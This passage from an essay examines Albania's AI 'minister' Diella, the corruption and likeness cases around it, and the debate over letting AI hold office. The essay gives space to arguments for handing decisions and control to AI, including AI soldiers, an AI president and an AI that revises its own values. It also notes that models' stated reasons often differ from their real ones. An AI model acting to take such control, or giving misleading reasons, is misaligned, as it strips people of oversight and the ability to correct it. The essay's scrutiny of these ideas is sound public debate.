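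No court has ruled on these allegations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists, reported in August that prosecutors had charged both officials but had not yet indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. In November, Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was still required to report to the prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

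The actor Anila Bisha, who had lent Diella her face and voice, sued the government in February 2026. She said her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania and that nobody had asked her about using her likeness for a minister. She asked the court to suspend the avatar and award her €1 million in damages. The government called the claim meaningless. A judge refused to suspend Diella while the main case continued, according to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that he also refused the damages.

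### What Diella has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot" and that outsiders did not know what data it relied on. In August 2026, IntelliNews noted that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

By then ministers were describing AI in procurement as a plan. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the government's target as autumn of the following year. On 7 October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised a start that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026).

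In November, Rama presented a new centralised system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business. He says in Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* that work on the system is just beginning. He also announced a second AI, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. Fourteen months after being appointed minister for procurement, Diella had therefore not yet taken on most of that role.

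Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País in early 2026 that it was too soon to assess Diella properly. That is still true of its effect on corruption, but Rama's promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption" can already be assessed. He made it before there was a working system to test.

### An honest scorer and a rigged tender

Suppose two firms bid to build a school, and a program scores them on price and quality.

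| | Price | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts 70% | Total if price counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | €9 million | 100 | 70 | 91 | 88 |
| Firm 2 | €10 million | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The program would produce the same totals whoever owned the firms. That is a real advantage in a country where family ties can influence official decisions, and the claim about mathematical loyalty is right on this point. But an official who wanted Firm 1 to win could set the weight on price at 70%, and the program would apply it.

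The allegations against AKSHI's leaders resemble this case. According to Albeu, prosecutors suspect them of favouring companies through unlawfully established criteria, while others in the group allegedly frightened competitors into dropping their appeals. A scoring program would have missed both, because it takes the criteria as given and scores only the bids that remain. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption* also raises the worry that somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence. Hoxhaj answers that there is a lot of suspicion, but that the government hasn't interfered in the investigation of the agency.

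Weighting the criteria in a tender is a small version of weighting society's goals. Procurement law at least gives losing bidders published criteria and a right to appeal. If an AI recommended giving extinction risk priority over basic needs, nobody could check the weights against a law. Diella's speech made headlines around the world without any calculation behind it. Calling the AI's recommendation "mathematical" might persuade people more easily than it would in procurement, although the calculation would depend on more contested premises.

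### How many people want AI to decide?

Some people would welcome a larger role for AI than assisting with procurement. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, draws on seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots for trust.

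A smaller share, about 37%, thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives could. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 21% of them would have trusted a chatbot more than their representative without thinking it would decide better.

The wording may explain part of this gap. The surveys, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, asked about 1,000 people in each round how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. Someone might report high trust because a chatbot helped with a tenancy dispute, which has little to do with setting taxes. A comparison with politicians also depends on how people feel about politicians, so someone who hardly trusts either can still rank the chatbot higher.

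The surveys also found that 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies behind them. Trusting a chatbot more than the company behind it can be reasonable when people test the product every day, but it is less reasonable for an AI in office, because the company could retrain it after the appointment.

Americans were much more sceptical when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April about particular kinds of decision. Only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. The figures were 32% and 56% for unbiased decisions, and 47% and 45% for accurate information.

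YouGov also asked how AI compares with people who do various things professionally. The table gives the percentages who thought AI was better.

| Ability | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |
| Writing legislation | 12% | 17% |

The forecasts are barely higher than the present figures, so most doubters apparently don't expect progress to solve the problem. Many may think ethical decisions belong to people however capable machines become, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

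These results are compatible because one organisation asked people around the world to compare chatbots with politicians, while the other asked Americans about ethics without mentioning politicians. None of the questions described here was about whether an AI should have the power to bind people who disagree with it. Even a large majority in favour would show only that the idea was popular, which is weaker than a vote to appoint a particular system with defined powers.

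### The argument for AI in positions of control

In October 2026, the writer Scott Alexander defended the idea of AI in public office on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He rejects "successionism", the belief that AIs should take over at humanity's expense, but finds "handoverism" plausible. This is the view that human interests come first, but that aligned AIs (those that reliably serve human interests) might protect them best if they were in control. His main premise is that the state is a service provider. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

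Alexander's most cautious proposal is to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself instead of to any person. Would-be tyrants today need workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey them, and many of those people believe in democracy. Once AI replaces both groups, whoever commands the military AIs could seize power. Requiring several leaders to approve each order would not prevent this, because those leaders could seize power together.

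This argument is serious because it applies even to people who want humans to stay in charge. But somebody has to define democracy for the machines beforehand. Suppose a court annuls an election and the president calls the ruling a coup. Both sides would claim to be defending democracy, and the army's programming would determine which side it backed. Alexander says that such a handover differs from relying on human soldiers mainly because it is more final. That is a large difference, since a country recruits new soldiers every year and soldiers can change their minds.

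His next proposal is a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. He imagines a candidate that is a perfectly aligned future version of the chatbot Claude, which cannot lie, has no self-interest, and has policy opinions closer to yours than any rival's. Most people who accept all that would struggle to justify voting for someone worse. But the AI's opinions could hardly be the closest match for every voter, because some people agree almost entirely with one of the human candidates. The AI would still have to decide between citizens who disagree, and being honest wouldn't settle whose priorities should win.

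Alexander also considers giving each citizen a personal AI delegate. It would learn its owner's politics from essays or a questionnaire, then spend thousands of hours negotiating laws with the other delegates. Owners could override their delegate and cast their own votes. This would leave citizens with more power than an AI president would, but few people could follow the negotiations well enough to know when to override their delegate.

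*Types of Handoff to AIs* illustrates a similar risk with a child king who trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Diella seems to be the opposite, with a minister's title but no visible power. A government could overstate an AI's role, as Rama's did, or understate it by keeping humans in office who approve whatever the system recommends.

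Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, went further than Alexander in a June 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter. The blogger argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than fixing today's values permanently or keeping humans in control. The case for reflection is good, since people in 1800 were wrong about slavery and we are probably wrong about something too. But voters who approved such an AI for its present values would also be approving future values that nobody could yet describe, so they would need a way to withdraw their approval later.

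### The argument for human primacy

On 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard against this kind of future. The Harvard Salient, a student publication that criticised the lecture, reports that Ball described a "Silent Consensus" in Silicon Valley and among regulators that, even if things go well, AI systems will end up making most economic and political decisions. He thought people should find this outrageous. He argued that humans built civilisation and that this history justifies their continued control over it. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

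Ball and Alexander agree that human interests come first. They disagree about whether self-government is only an instrumental goal, valuable because it produces good laws, or partly a final goal, valuable in itself. Alexander treats it like any other service, which a better provider should replace. Ball thinks people would lose something important even if a machine made better laws, much as some people prefer to bring up their own children although a team of experts might do it better. No measure of an AI's performance could settle this disagreement, because Ball doesn't value self-government only for the laws it produces.

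Ball's appeal to history is the weaker part of his case. Most people now living did little to build civilisation, and a newborn has as much right to a future say as an engineer. A better reason to give people a say is that they have to live under the decisions. This doesn't depend on what their ancestors achieved, and it would also support giving AIs a say if they turned out to have interests of their own.

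The Salient objects that Ball offers no account of what makes human life valuable, and that his remedies could concentrate power. It reports that he favours restricting some information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. If so, his proposal has the problem Alexander starts from, since human control could mean control by very few people.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility, and that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). His point about responsibility is relevant to the opposition's question in Albania. If the law treated Diella as a person, Rama could blame it for a corrupt contract, but no court could usefully fine or imprison it.

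A month later, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a compact that includes human oversight and independent checks. Governments that disagree about most other things might sign it, because it doesn't specify which humans must be in control. The independent checks matter at least as much as human oversight, because a dictator with an obedient AI army would satisfy a requirement for human control alone.

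### From "decides better" to "may decide"

Much of the case for AI in office depends on an argument of this form:

- The system makes better public decisions than elected officials do.
- Therefore it may make binding decisions for the public.

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls this step the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent. A neighbour who is brilliant with money has no right to take over your bank account. Expertise gives people a reason to listen, and perhaps to hand over a decision, but it doesn't by itself give the expert the right to decide.

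Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. He also thinks the quality of decisions matters, and he defends democracy partly because it does better than choosing at random. But he also requires that the justification for anyone's power be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it. Rule by experts fails this requirement because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

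A defender of AI could answer that tests will identify the expert, and that may work for a question such as which bridge design will stand. But to test judgement about society's goals, the testers would first have to agree on the right answers, such as how many people's unmet needs outweigh one death.

Estlund's requirement could also do harm. Suppose an AI could prevent a famine that a quarrelling parliament would allow. If we insisted on a justification that all reasonable people accept, many people might die, and most of us would probably want the AI to act. But an emergency is a reason to grant temporary powers to pursue a goal that nearly everyone shares, not a right to choose society's goals.

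Consent can fix the argument in ordinary cases. If citizens knowingly appoint an AI for a limited task and can dismiss it, its skill is a good reason to choose it, and their choice gives it authority. The players who voted for DeepMind's sharing rules gave those rules a little authority in this way. Alexander's AI president would also have authority, because it would have to win an election. His argument is therefore stronger as advice to voters than as a claim that better service alone gives an AI authority.

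### Central banks and courts

Elected governments already let unelected experts make binding decisions, so defenders of AI in office can reasonably ask why a machine is different. The table compares two familiar examples with Diella's planned role and with an AI that sets long-term goals.

| Decision-maker | Who sets the goal | Who answers for decisions | How people can challenge them |
|---|---|---|---|
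| Central bank | Elected politicians, usually by law | The governor and board | Parliament can question the governor or change the law |
| Court | Legislators and the constitution | Judges, who publish reasons | The losing side can appeal, and voters can seek a new law |
| Diella, as planned | The government and procurement law | Rama, under the decree | Bidders can check the process by hand, according to Rama |
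| AI that sets long-term goals | The AI | Nobody, unless a law names someone | Critics have no agreed standard to appeal to |

Central banking is a precedent that supports giving an AI a task like Diella's. The British government sets the inflation target, for example, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it expects will meet that target. The bank's choices affect borrowers and savers differently, so the task involves value judgements, but politicians can change the target if they dislike the results.

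Constitutional courts are a better precedent for an AI with wider powers. Judges decide whether a punishment is cruel or a law treats people equally, which are questions about values, and they can overrule elected governments. But they have to interpret a text that others wrote and publish their reasons, including dissents, and politicians usually choose their successors. A country could impose similar conditions on an AI by giving it a fixed term, requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing appeals to human judges. Estlund's argument doesn't rule this out, because his objection applies equally to humans who claim power on the basis of expertise alone.

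Those conditions would be hard to meet at present. People appealing a decision need to know the real reason for it, but Freedman and Toni found that the reason a model gives is often not the one that drove its choice. A judge who overturned the stated reason might leave the actual one untouched. The reviewers also need enough time and independent expertise to disagree with the system, or they will be like the child king.

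Albania's government has promised some such checks. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that the process won't be confined to Diella's screen and that anyone with concerns will be able to follow it and check it manually. The EU's 2024 AI law would require more. According to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, the law treats AI tools for public decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights, but it doesn't yet bind Albania.

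A manual check would catch arithmetic errors and bids that the program wrongly excluded. It would catch what prosecutors allege at AKSHI only if it also covered who set the criteria and if bidders could appeal without fear.

Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A government can usually rerun a badly scored tender, but it can't restore an old forest that it cleared because an AI had prioritised economic growth. A parliament that let an AI choose such a goal would therefore need the power to suspend the decision before any clearing began.
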